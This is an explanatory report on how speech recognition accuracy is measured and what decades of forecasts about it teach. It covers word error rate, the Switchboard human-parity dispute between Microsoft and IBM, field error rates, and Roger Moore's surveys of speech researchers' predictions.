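# What decades of speech recognition forecasts teach about predicting AI deployment

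## How speech recognition is measured, and when a forecast counts as fulfilled

Speech recognition software turns spoken words into text, or into a choice among known commands. Phone dictation, voice assistants, automatic captions, many company telephone lines and programs that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation depend on it. Since the 1970s, researchers, executives and market analysts have forecast when it would transcribe speech as well as people do, and when it would replace typing, telephone operators and transcribers. Many of those forecasts are now old enough to check, which makes them useful for predicting how fast other kinds of AI will spread. Checking them takes care because "it works" can mean several things, and the usual score for speech recognisers measures only one of them.

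### What a recogniser does, and what makes its job harder

A recogniser turns a sound recording into a string of words. Some systems, such as automated telephone lines, may only need to decide whether the caller said "yes" or "no".

Speech recognition is easier when there are fewer possible words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, say engineers long ago solved tasks with a two-word vocabulary, or with the eleven words people use for spoken digits. Transcribing videos or conversations means choosing among 60,000 words or more. Vocabulary size is only a rough guide to difficulty, because context rules out most words at any given point. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, preferred perplexity, which is roughly the average number of words the system has to choose between at each step. Perplexity is 10 for a string of digits.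 For sentences read aloud from business newspapers, it ranged from 45 to 160, even though the vocabulary had at least 5,000 words.

Unplanned speech is harder to recognize than planned speech. People reading aloud or talking to a machine slow down and speak clearly, while people talking to each other abandon sentences and talk over one another. Jurafsky and Martin report that roughly the best systems of 2023 and 2024 got 1.4% of words wrong on clean audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, 11% on calls between family members, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with microphones across the room.

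Noise and unfamiliar speakers make recognition harder, even in current products. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven real-time systems in October and November 2026. On recordings of audiobook sentences played across a room where several other people were talking, the systems got between 38.7% and 94.9% of the words wrong. On clips of Emirati Arabic, error rates ran from about 49% to 62%, though part of that may be because the dialect has no standard spelling.

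A claim that speech recognition is "95% accurate" means very little unless it specifies which recordings were used. Researchers therefore score and compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of recordings with agreed transcripts. NIST, the American standards agency, scored broadcast news, telephone conversation and meetings as separate tasks in the tests described on its *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page. Lippmann warned that recognisers developed for one set of recordings generally did worse on others, because their builders had tuned them so carefully to the first.

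### Word error rate

The standard score is the word error rate, or WER. A scoring program lines up the machine's transcript with a correct one, using the fewest possible corrections, and counts substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). Then:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words actually spoken

Suppose a nurse says "call the pharmacy and order ten insulin pens for Maria" and the software writes "call a pharmacy and order insulin pens for for Maria". The software has substituted "a" for "the", deleted "ten" and inserted an extra "for". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 30%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions add errors without adding to the number of words spoken.

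Before counting errors, scorers usually remove capital letters and punctuation, and they often treat "$100" and "one hundred dollars" as the same. This is reasonable for testing whether the software recognised the words, but less so when someone has to send the text unedited. On quiet English dictation, Mansoor and colleagues measured WERs between 3.9% and 13.6%. When they also counted errors in capitals and punctuation, the range rose to 8.8–22.8%.

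The larger problem is that WER gives all errors equal weight, so a wrong drug name counts as much as a wrong "the". The nurse can ignore "a pharmacy" and the doubled "for", but the missing "ten" spoils the order. Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, found that medical terms make up only 2.7% of the words in one set of mock doctor's consultations. A system could therefore get every one of them wrong, transcribe everything else perfectly, and still have an excellent-looking WER of under 3%.

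Real systems have more trouble with the words that matter. Wei and Zhao (2026), in *KeyASRBench*, tested seven recognisers on ten hours of Chinese and English speech, mostly podcasts and technical discussions. Overall error rates ran from 5% to 13%, but the same systems got 14% to 34% of the key names and phrases wrong. Many of the clips were chosen because three of the seven systems had trouble with them, which inflates those figures, but the systems still got 11% to 27% wrong on a smaller set chosen without reference to any model's output. Two of the systems differed by 0.04 percentage points in overall error on the Chinese clips but by almost 15 points on the key phrases, so a buyer comparing only overall error rates could not have told them apart.

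Li and Ray (2026), in *mu-bench*, found that the two measures gave opposite results. In calls to an AI banking agent, WER was lower when callers gave a name, an address or a code than in the rest of the conversation (15.0% against 18.7%), but more of those utterances contained an error that changed the meaning (28.6% against 17.0%). Part of the difference in results comes from the scoring rule, which treats any misspelled piece of a name or code as serious, though that rule seems right for a bank.

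WER can also make a system look worse than it is. *Building Accurate Low Latency ASR for Streaming Voice Search* (2023) reports that about 62% of the recogniser's mistakes did not harm the search, because they affected minor words or produced harmless variants such as plurals. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (2021) reports that a WER of 15% on Google's voice assistant corresponded to a success rate of around 80% for commands to household devices. An assistant can miss a word and still switch on the right lamp. The number that matters to a user is therefore the task success rate, the share of whole tasks (a note, a call, an order) that end acceptably, which cannot be determined from WER alone.

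### From wrong words to spoiled tasks

Small error rates add up over the length of a task. Researchers call the share of sentences with at least one mistake the sentence error rate. If each word independently has the same probability *w* of being wrong, the sentence error rate for sentences of *n* words is 1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*. With a 5% chance of error per word, about 40% of ten-word sentences would contain a mistake.

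| Chance of error per word | 10-word sentence | 50-word message | 200-word note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

*Share of texts with at least one error, if errors were independent.*

Halving the word error rate from 10% to 5% is a large advance in a laboratory, but on this arithmetic it hardly changes the experience of someone dictating 50-word messages, because nearly all of them still need a correction. Getting 95% of ten-word sentences completely right requires a word error rate of about 0.5%. For 200-word notes, the same target requires an error rate of about one word in 3,900.

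In practice, however, recognition errors are not independent. Recognisers use the surrounding words to help choose the next one, so one error makes another more likely. A slammed door or a mumbled phrase can also cause errors in several words at once. Jurafsky and Martin call errors on neighbouring words "extremely dependent" on each other. *Analysis of the errors produced by the 2004 BBN speech recognition system* (Duta, Schwartz and Makhoul, 2006) found that many of the remaining errors in a leading system of the time were clustered and had specific causes.

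At a WER of 5%, 1,000 sentences of ten words each contain 500 errors. If the errors are independent, they damage about 400 sentences, or 40%. If they always arrive five to a sentence, they damage only 100. Errors tend to cluster, so the 40% figure probably overstates how many sentences contain a mistake and understates how bad the damaged ones are. Mansoor and colleagues give an extreme example in which a WER of 9% across eleven sentences of similar length could mean one error in every eleven words or one whole sentence missing from otherwise correct text. The missing sentence may be worse, because nothing on the screen marks the gap and the user has to remember what should have been there. That raises the correction cost, which is the time or money spent finding and repairing errors.

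Errors also cluster by person and by situation. In the same tests, one product had a WER of 1.2% when 107 people read a passage aloud in a studio, and 8.1% when they whispered it. The whispering results varied widely by person, and 17 of the 107 had error rates of 20% or more. Two other products were almost tied on quiet English dictation, at 7.4% and 7.3%, but scored 34.7% and 8.8% on a small set of whispered messages. For a person whose voice or office causes many errors, the product mostly fails, day after day.

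Average accuracy is the share of words a system gets right over a whole test, while reliability is how consistently it completes the task for a particular speaker in a particular room. A system can have high average accuracy and still be unreliable. The last-mile reliability gap is the difference between a system's benchmark score and the task success rate that a given use requires.

Benchmarks also leave out failures that happen before transcription starts. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) describes a month-long study in people's homes that used a separate recording device to capture what users said. Nearly a quarter of 2,552 requests ended in an error. Many studies would have missed some of these errors because they rely on company logs, which typically omit requests that fail to wake the device. Users caused some of the errors,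 for example by saying "Alexis" instead of "Alexa", but the error rate stayed between 20% and 30% in all four weeks, so practice did not remove the problem. This is a field error rate, the error rate in actual use. It counts failed requests rather than word errors, so it is not directly comparable to WER.

### Four dates

Imagine a forecast that "computers will take dictation within ten years". Ten years later a laboratory system does well on a test of read sentences, a company sells a dictation program, its buyers spend their evenings correcting the output, and most offices still type. The forecaster can say the prediction came true and a critic can say it failed, and both have evidence. They are talking about different events, each with its own date:

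1. The benchmark date, when a system reaches a stated score on a named test. Claims of human parity, a score no worse than human transcribers' on a given benchmark, belong here.
2. The sale date, when customers can buy a product that does the task.
3. The unsupervised date, when the product does the task in ordinary use without a person checking each result. The evidence is a task success rate, or an intervention rate (the share of transactions in which a person has to step in), that stays within what the use can tolerate.
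4. The adoption date, when more than half of the people or firms who could use the product rely on it routinely.

Forecasters often leave it unclear which event they mean, though some surveys try to prevent this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told respondents: "Think feasibility, not adoption," which rules out the adoption date. The question also specified "unaided machines", so it is closer to asking when machines can work unsupervised than when they will reach a benchmark score.

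The events also need not happen in the order listed. In 1997 Lippmann found that machine error rates on quiet read speech were often more than ten times those of people, but companies were already selling recognisers that succeeded in a few narrow applications. Lippmann also reported that researchers then commonly believed recognisers would become commonplace only once they came close to human performance in everyday listening conditions. That belief is a forecast about the order of two events on the list, and it can be checked against the later record.

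Some of the four dates are harder to establish than others. Published scores fix the benchmark date, and a product launch fixes the sale date to within weeks. The adoption date depends on who counts as a potential user, so a percentage can't establish it unless the population is stated. The unsupervised date is usually the hardest to establish, because companies tend to keep intervention rates in their own records, and a demonstration to journalists can't replace that data. This report looks for all four dates in each of the following cases, and leaves a date open if the event has not yet happened or the only evidence for it is a seller's claim.

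## The race to match human transcribers on telephone conversations

Speech researchers have set numerical targets since 1971 and have met the big ones, the first on time. The benchmark date is therefore the best documented of the four. In several cases, a system met its target when dependable use was still years away.

### The 1971 target and how Harpy met it

An early dated forecast was too optimistic. In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who later directed computing research at the US defence research agency ARPA, estimated that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, according to *Communications of the ACM*. In 1969, four years after that deadline, John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Labs, wrote a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* asking whether the work was worth doing. In his summary, reproduced in IEEE's *Speech Rec* (2021), he wrote that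 "General-purpose speech recognition seems far away" and that special-purpose recognition was "severely limited".

Pierce based his case on how much listeners guess. *Whither Speech Recognition* (Furui, 2015) retells his letter's example of a noisy train, where native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English can't, because they know enough about the language to fill the gaps in what they hear. Pierce concluded that general recognition would need a machine with something like a native speaker's intelligence and command of the language. According to Furui, the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research, and a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it a few years later.

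ARPA was still interested, and it asked a study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University what a research programme could achieve. KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program* describes two versions of the plan. The first called for a 10,000-word vocabulary over the telephone by 1973. The group judged that three years was too short and wrote an easier specification with a 1976 deadline. The system would have to handle continuous speech from many cooperative speakers of General American English, in a quiet room, through a good microphone, with about 1,000 words and a highly artificial grammar. Its semantic error, the share of requests it misunderstood badly enough to do the wrong thing, had to stay under 10%. The group gave this a moderate chance of success.

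Forecasters can learn more from what the group cut from the task than from its deadline. It made the deadline credible by removing telephone speech, nine-tenths of the vocabulary and natural grammar, which are much of what makes speech hard to recognise.

Harpy, a system that Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy built at Carnegie Mellon, met the specification in September 1976. It handled 1,011 words with a semantic error of 5%. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* fairly described the result as a rare five-year prediction in AI that came true "on time and within budget". Carnegie Mellon's first attempt, Hearsay-I, had got 45% of words wrong across a range of tasks in 1972.

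Harpy relied on its builders deciding in advance what a person could say. They wrote a grammar for requests to a document-retrieval program, then compiled it with the pronunciations of the words and the ways neighbouring words run together into a single network. Each path through the network was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. Harpy matched the incoming sound against the paths from left to right, keeping at each step only those that fitted nearly as well as the best one, and returned the sentence on the winning path. This was fast, and Harpy could recover from a mumbled word because the rest of the sentence usually ruled out the alternatives. But a sentence outside the grammar had no path, so Harpy could at best return a different sentence.

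Reddy's figures for a sister system, Hearsay-II, give an idea of how much accuracy depended on the grammar. With the same 1,011 words, Hearsay-II got about 16% of sentences wrong using Harpy's grammar and 42% wrong using a more complex one, and its semantic error rose from 16% to 26%. Lippmann reports a similar effect in a later 1,000-word test. A leading recogniser got 3.6% of words wrong when a grammar limited which word could follow which, and 17% wrong when any word could follow any other. People listening to nonsense sentences, where grammar and meaning give almost no help, missed about 2% of words.

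The test conditions were narrow in other ways too. KubeDojo lists five speakers, a close-talking microphone, 20 to 30 sentences from each speaker to tune the system, and a computing cost of about five dollars per sentence. Harpy needed about 80 seconds of processing for each second of speech. Although it had met a 1,000-word target, it still made errors on strings of digits when Reddy's group tested it. The error rate was 2% with tuning, 7% across 20 speakers without tuning, and up to 11% over a telephone line.

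Dennis Klatt, an MIT speech scientist and member of the study group, published the standard review of the programme in 1977. He compared each system's score with the number of words its grammar allowed at each point in a sentence. By that measure Harpy had a much easier task than the two competing systems from outside Carnegie Mellon, whose grammars allowed several times as many words. Those systems scored far worse, and it is hard to know how much of the difference came from better engineering and how much from a more restrictive grammar.

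Harpy's success established only that the benchmark was met in 1976. ARPA did not immediately continue the same line of research, and Pierce's objection still stood, because he had never denied in his letter that machines could handle small, restricted tasks.

### Fast progress on reading, slow progress on conversation

In the mid-1980s the agency, by then called DARPA, began funding speech research again. Charles Wayne, the programme manager, organised the research around shared tests, in which every laboratory ran its system on the same recordings. Once researchers reached a low error rate on a test, DARPA moved on to a harder one.

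The race started with Resource Management, a set of read sentences of the kind someone might use to query a naval database, such as "Are there fourteen ships at sea". The lowest error rate fell from about 20% to 3.6% over roughly four years. Later tests used business news read aloud, then radio and television news. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported a lowest error rate of 13.5% on broadcast news, down from 16.2% a year earlier, for systems with no limit on computing time. The best system that could process the recordings in less than ten times their length had an error rate of 16.1%, and even that system would have been far too slow for live captions.

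The hardest tests used telephone conversations, most of them from two collections called Switchboard and CallHome. For Switchboard, researchers in the early 1990s paid for 260 hours of calls in which 543 Americans talked to strangers about a set topic, such as credit cards. The CallHome calls were between friends and relatives, who could talk about anything.

Error rates on Switchboard started at about 67%. In the April 1995 evaluation, the best system reached 43%, or 50% without adapting to the speaker's voice, according to ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University. By autumn 1997, the six competing laboratories had error rates between 35.1% and 42.5% on a newer set of Switchboard calls, and between 53.7% and 58.2% on CallHome.

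| Test | Year | Lowest machine error rate | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval database queries, read aloud | 1991 | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Business news, read aloud | 1995 | 6.6% | about 0.4% |
| Broadcast news | 1998 | 13.5% | – |
| Calls between strangers (Switchboard) | 1995 | 43% | 4% |
| Calls between strangers (Switchboard-II) | 1997 | 35.1% | – |
| Calls between friends and family (CallHome) | 1997 | 53.7% | – |

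*Figures from Lippmann, Pallett and colleagues and ISIP. The human figure for business news is a majority vote of three listeners.*

Much of the difficulty came from the way people talk to each other. In one experiment Lippmann describes, people held Switchboard-style conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. The recogniser got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversations and 28.8% in the readings, even though the words were identical. Results also depended on the microphone. The business-news system's error rate rose from 6.6% with a close-talking microphone to about 24% with a cheap one, while human error rose from roughly 0.4% to 0.8%.

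Effort alone did not reduce error rates much. At a 1996 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University, four teams tried new ways of handling conversational speech, including models of casual pronunciation and of changes in speaking style. Three teams cut error rates that started between 46% and 55% by about one percentage point, and the fourth cut its rate from 64.9% to 59%.

This pattern misleads forecasters who extend a curve. The error rate on the naval queries fell by roughly a third every year. If Switchboard's error rate had fallen as fast from 43% in April 1995, it would have reached 4%, the rate then quoted for human transcribers, around the end of 2000. Instead it fell by an average of about 9% a year, and the best systems were only getting close to 4% in 2017. Progress on Switchboard was also fast at first, when the error rate fell from 67% to 43%. Some of the early progress on any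 new test probably comes from tuning the vocabulary, grammar and training recordings to fit it, and a system can make those gains only once.

### The plateau and the neural networks

Through the 1990s and 2000s, most speech recognisers used the same statistical design, the hidden Markov model. It treats speech as a chain of hidden states, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. Engineers estimate these probabilities from transcribed recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) describes two decades of refinement during which no other design overtook it.

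Measurement also lapsed. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) remark in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* that researchers had not used the 2002, 2003 and 2004 telephone test sets from DARPA's programme for more than a decade. Some of the apparent plateau in the record therefore reflects missing measurements.

Progress sped up around 2011, when researchers kept most of the old design but used a deep neural network to identify which speech sound each thin slice of audio was likely to contain. A Microsoft group under Frank Seide cut the error rate on telephone conversations by about a third in a single step. IBM's laboratory reduced it further, and both companies later used neural networks to predict the next word as well. Saon and colleagues at IBM report Switchboard error rates of 14%, then 8.0%, 6.6% and 5.8%, all within a few years. Extrapolating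 from the 2000s would have put human-level transcription decades away, while a forecast extrapolated from 1991 would have put it in 2000.

### Microsoft's parity claim

Microsoft reported the 5.8% error rate in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), which said that the company's system now made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on a standard set of Switchboard and CallHome calls from 2000. Speech researchers had been trying in surveys since 1997 to predict when such an announcement would come.

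To claim that their system matched human transcribers, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft needed a reliable human error rate. Researchers had quoted 4% for years, but the team traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no published data behind it. They measured their own using Microsoft's existing transcription process. Every week the company sent dozens of hours of recordings to a large transcription firm, where one person typed a transcript from scratch and a second listened again and corrected it. One week the researchers added the test calls to the batch without comment. The transcripts had a word error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the machine.

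These margins are tiny. The Switchboard portion contains about 21,400 words, so 0.1 percentage points is about 21 words. Two of the Microsoft researchers, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), ran the standard significance tests in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* and found no reliable difference between the human and machine scores. It is fair to say that the machine matched this transcription service, but not that it did better than people.

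The machine's result also depended on merging the outputs of several recognisers. Individually, they had error rates between 6.4% and 7.7% on Switchboard, so none of them would have matched the transcribers alone. Merging is a legitimate technique, but it works for people too. Lippmann found that taking the majority vote of several listeners sometimes halves the human error rate.

The machine's errors resembled those of human transcribers. At a 2017 speech conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors a correct transcript beside a human version and a machine version, both unlabelled, and asked which one a person had typed. The visitors got 188 of 353 right, or 53%, about what they would get by guessing. The machine and the transcribers also tended to make more errors on the same speakers.

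The machine did differ from the transcribers in one kind of mistake. It often wrote "uh-huh" where the speaker had said "uh" or "um", 45 times on CallHome against 5 for the transcribers. This hardly matters in a transcript, but in a conversation "um" holds the speaker's turn, while "uh-huh" invites the other person to carry on. A telephone agent that confused the two would interrupt people, and word error rate does not measure that problem.

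### IBM's reply

Saon and colleagues thought 5.9% was a high error rate for a professional, so they had the same calls transcribed again, much more carefully. Appen, a transcription company, chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work and briefed them on the conventions behind the official transcripts. The first pass took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of audio. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked everything.

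| Transcript | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's usual transcription firm | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's 2016 system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| IBM's 2017 system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

*Word error rates on the same calls, from Saon and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues.*

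IBM used its best transcriber as the human standard and concluded that machines had not reached parity on Switchboard and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream". The disagreement over Switchboard is mostly about which transcriber to use as the standard, since IBM's own system beat one of the three checked transcribers and lost to the other two. The case against parity is much stronger on CallHome, where all three transcribers comfortably beat both machines even before the fourth person corrected their work.

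Stolcke and Droppo offered a reason for the gap between the two human scores on CallHome. Microsoft's transcribers heard short clips from one side of the line, as the machine did. IBM's could apparently hear the entire conversation, which helps a lot with family nicknames and half-finished references. Microsoft's transcribers also skipped more words. They left out "I" 73 times on CallHome, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber. Stolcke and Droppo concluded that human accuracy has no fixed value, because the error rate would fall again if more people were hired and allowed to confer.

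A company can reach parity with humans by hiring cheaper transcribers for the comparison. McGuire describes a 2015 claim that a recogniser called Deep Speech 2 had matched people on read newspaper sentences. It got 3.6% and 5.0% of words wrong on two sets, while people recruited online got 5.0% and 8.1% wrong. In the 1990s studies that Lippmann collected, listeners transcribing sentences from the same newspaper had error rates of about 1% in one experiment and 2.6% in another. The sentences and rules differed, but Deep Speech 2 would probably have made more errors than those listeners.

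For forecasting, Microsoft's ordinary transcription firm seems the more useful baseline, because it is what a customer would otherwise have hired. IBM's baseline is better for measuring how much of the speech a machine still misses. A forecast of "human parity" that doesn't specify the transcribers is ambiguous, because the choice can change the date it comes true by several years. In August 2017 Microsoft reported a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard with a newer system, which equalled IBM's best transcriber. On CallHome the best published error rate was still about 9% in 2020, well above the same transcriber's 6.8%.

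### Problems with the test itself

IBM also complained that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the recordings that laboratories use for training, some in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues thought their models were memorising these voices. The CallHome test gave no such advantage because only 15 of the nearly 2,000 hours in IBM's training set were CallHome recordings.

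Stolcke and Droppo checked whether Microsoft's system did better on speakers it had trained on. Its error rate was 7.5% for the four unfamiliar speakers and 5.9% for the rest. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same difference, 7.7% against 6.0%, so the four were probably just harder to understand. This is a good argument, but four speakers are weak evidence either way.

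IBM's own results on other telephone recordings are a better clue. One of the networks in its system had an error rate of 7.2% on the Switchboard test and between 9.6% and 10.7% on four sets of telephone recordings from 2002 to 2004. Those calls may be harder, but very careful transcribers had disagreed with each other on only 4.1% to 4.5% of words in recordings from the 2003 set, which doesn't suggest that people found them difficult. The Switchboard test probably understated the machines' error rates by a few points, perhaps because the voices were familiar or because researchers had spent years tuning systems to the same two hours of speech.

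The official transcripts used to score the systems also contained errors. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues paid a linguist to recheck them. The biggest fault came from a script that had expanded every contraction, so "I'm" appeared as "I am". With corrected transcripts and some changes to the scoring rules, IBM's record word error rate on Switchboard fell from 4.3% to 2.3%. Correcting the transcripts alone lowered the error rate of every system they tested by about two percentage points, whereas Microsoft and IBM had argued over differences of less than one point.

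Faria and colleagues also scored commercial services available in early 2022. Four speech recognisers got between 4.5% and 9.7% of words wrong. Two human services that labelled the speakers got 4.3% and 4.8% wrong, and two that didn't label them got about 12% and 13% wrong. The most accurate recogniser cost 3.3 cents a minute, while the two more accurate human services cost $1.25 and $2.75. On this kind of call, a customer could therefore get roughly the same error rate for less than 3% of the price.

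Even so, people and machines made different kinds of errors. People mostly left words out, often stutters and repetitions. About 97% of the words they did write were right, even at the two services with high error rates. For the commercial machines, the figure was between 93% and 96%. Leaving out a repeated "I" does no harm, but a wrong word can mislead the reader, so a machine transcript needed more checking than a human one with the same word error rate. IBM's research system, at 98%, beat the humans on this measure too, but it was not on sale.

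### What happened on real calls

ISIP said in a 2000 talk that performance in the field is typically two to four times worse than in an evaluation. By that rule of thumb, a system with a 5% error rate on Switchboard would have an error rate of 10% to 20% in the field.

In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) ran three leading commercial recognisers on 50 real customer calls about insurance, finance, travel bookings and mobile phone service. They also had two professionals transcribe the calls. Most of the team worked at Avaya, which sells call-centre systems.

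| System | Switchboard | CallHome | Real call-centre calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 15.9% | 16.5% |

*Word error rates from Szymański and colleagues.*

The old rule holds up, and the figures separate two causes that it combines. The best published error rate on Switchboard at the time was about 5%, and the commercial products' rate on the same recordings was a little over twice that. On real calls, the products' error rate was 1.5 to 1.7 times their Switchboard rate, or 3.3 to 3.8 times the best published rate.

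The first of these losses comes from the test conditions. Research teams usually receive test calls already cut into separate stretches of speech, and they train a language model on similar conversations. Szymański and colleagues gave each product five minutes of continuous audio, as a customer would, so it had to find the speech itself, and it had only a general-purpose language model. The second loss comes from what people say to call centres. Error rates were highest on the booking and mobile phone calls, at 18% to 23%, and the researchers attributed this to the dates, prices, places and product names in them.

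The study covers only fifty calls, with 2.2 hours of actual speech, and for legal reasons the authors could neither release the recordings nor name the products. Its most useful result may be that error rates on CallHome were within about a percentage point of those on real calls for all three systems, while error rates on Switchboard were far too low. The industry had announced parity with human transcribers on Switchboard but was still well behind them on CallHome.

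Error rates were higher still for conversation recorded at a distance from the microphone. Szymański and colleagues cite rates between 46% and 73% for systems of that period on recordings of real dinner parties. Jurafsky and Martin report that the best systems a few years later still had an error rate of 25.5%, or about one word in four.

### Errors that fall on particular people

Benchmarks also use a narrow range of voices. Szymański and colleagues point out that non-native speakers hardly appear in the standard sets. For *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with Black and white Americans through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five showed the gap. A single score on Switchboard could not have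 revealed this, and neither could the parity papers, which compared only the total errors of machines and human transcribers.

Recognisers now do much better with some groups of speakers they used to handle badly, and a foreign accent alone no longer seems to make a good recogniser fail. In 2025 McGuire tested five current recognisers on people whose first language was Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish or Vietnamese. The lowest match error rate was 5.4% on sentences read aloud and 6.3% when the speakers told a story from pictures. Match error rate adds inserted words to the denominator, so it comes out slightly lower than WER. McGuire used clean laboratory recordings of one person at a time, so these figures are closer to a best case than to a field error rate.

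The way a person articulates can still cause a speech recogniser to make many errors, even when the person is a native speaker. Nine to ten years after the parity dispute, *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) tested CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's open-source Whisper model, on thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. Each man talked for about five minutes in a quiet room with a microphone round his neck. The average error rate was 9.88%, but individual rates ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%. Nine of the men were between 6% and 8.5%, and two others were above 14%.

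Wormald and Harrington found no single cause. The man with the worst transcript spoke fast, with loose articulation and his tongue set well forward, and he often broke off in the middle of words. Another man broke off about as often and got a transcript of ordinary quality. The man with the best transcript also spoke quickly, but he finished his sounds. The combination of traits caused the trouble, and Wormald and Harrington argue that demographic categories alone can't predict it. In this small sample the recogniser did better with men from Punjabi families than with the others, the opposite of what someone thinking only about ethnic accents would expect.

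These numbers may make the machine look slightly better than it is, because the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting its output, and people who start from a draft tend to leave some of its errors uncorrected. But CrisperWhisper is only one open model, and stronger products exist. The best real-time system in Mansoor and colleagues' tests got only 3.9% of words wrong, though on quiet dictation rather than conversation. Some recent recognisers also write sentences that nobody spoke, which matters most in medical notes.

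ISIP's talk in 2000 gave another rule, that a word error rate below 10% is acceptable. The average in Bradford and Leicester just meets that standard. An organisation that used the recogniser for interviews with these thirteen men would have ten acceptable transcripts and three unacceptable ones, with no simple way of knowing beforehand which three.

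## What speech researchers predicted in five surveys, 1997 to 2021

Roger Moore, a speech scientist at the University of Sheffield, kept a record of what speech researchers expected to happen. In 1997 he gave twelve statements to the people attending ASRU, a workshop on automatic speech recognition and understanding that the engineering society IEEE runs every two years. Each statement described a possible event, such as most telephone menus accepting speech. Attendees wrote the year they thought it would happen, or an X for "never".

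Moore repeated the survey in 2003, 2009, 2015 and 2021, adding statements until there were thirty. He kept the original twelve word for word, so the answers show whether an event came any closer over the years. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports the combined results.

The 1997 answers were not published until 2005, when Moore printed them beside those of 2003 in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*. 1997 was an exciting year for the field, with large American and European research programmes under way and the first programs for dictating at normal speed newly on sale, but the answers were gloomier than the organisers expected. Moore recalls that the attendees discussed how funding agencies might react and agreed not to publish.

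The median answer in 1997 was only 13 years away, so the researchers had not lost hope. But anyone forecasting from public sources in those eight years would have seen product launches and benchmark scores, not the more cautious dates that researchers gave in private. People whose income depends on a technology have a reason not to publish their doubts, which probably biases published forecasts towards optimism.

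| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median year | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Years ahead of the survey | 13 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| "Never" | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |
| "Never", without the two least serious statements | 8% | 13% | 17% | 8% | under 1% |

*Answers to the twelve original statements, from Moore and Marxer. The last row averages their figures for ten of the statements.*

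The median is the year by which half the respondents expected an event to have happened, and "never" seems to count as later than any date. In 2003, for example, 47% of respondents said "never" to one statement and the rest gave dates averaging 2033, but the median was 2100.

In the 12 years between the first survey and the third, the median predicted date moved 18 years later. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the predicted advances were generally no nearer than they had been. The 2015 survey reversed the trend. Moore and Marxer suspect that the launch of Apple's Siri in 2011 and the growing success of neural networks restored people's confidence.

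### How much weight the answers can bear

Moore and Marxer describe the 2021 results as a dramatic rise in optimism. The median forecast distance hardly changed, from ten years to nine, so their claim depends on the fall in "never" answers from 17% to 2%. Much of that fall comes from two partly joking statements: that there would be no more need for speech research, and that hoarseness from talking to computers would become a leading cause of time off work, with people buying keyboards as an alternative. These two received about 60% of all "never" answers in both 1997 and 2015. Without them, the share still falls, from 8% to under 1%.

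Only 21 people answered in 2021, so each was nearly 5% of the sample. If 13% of the whole research community thought an event would never happen, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of 21 randomly chosen members said so. A "never" share of 0% in that survey is therefore weak evidence that no one in the community still held that view. The median is also uncertain, because if the 21 answers were a random sample, sorted by predicted date, the community's true median could plausibly lie anywhere between the 6th and the 16th.

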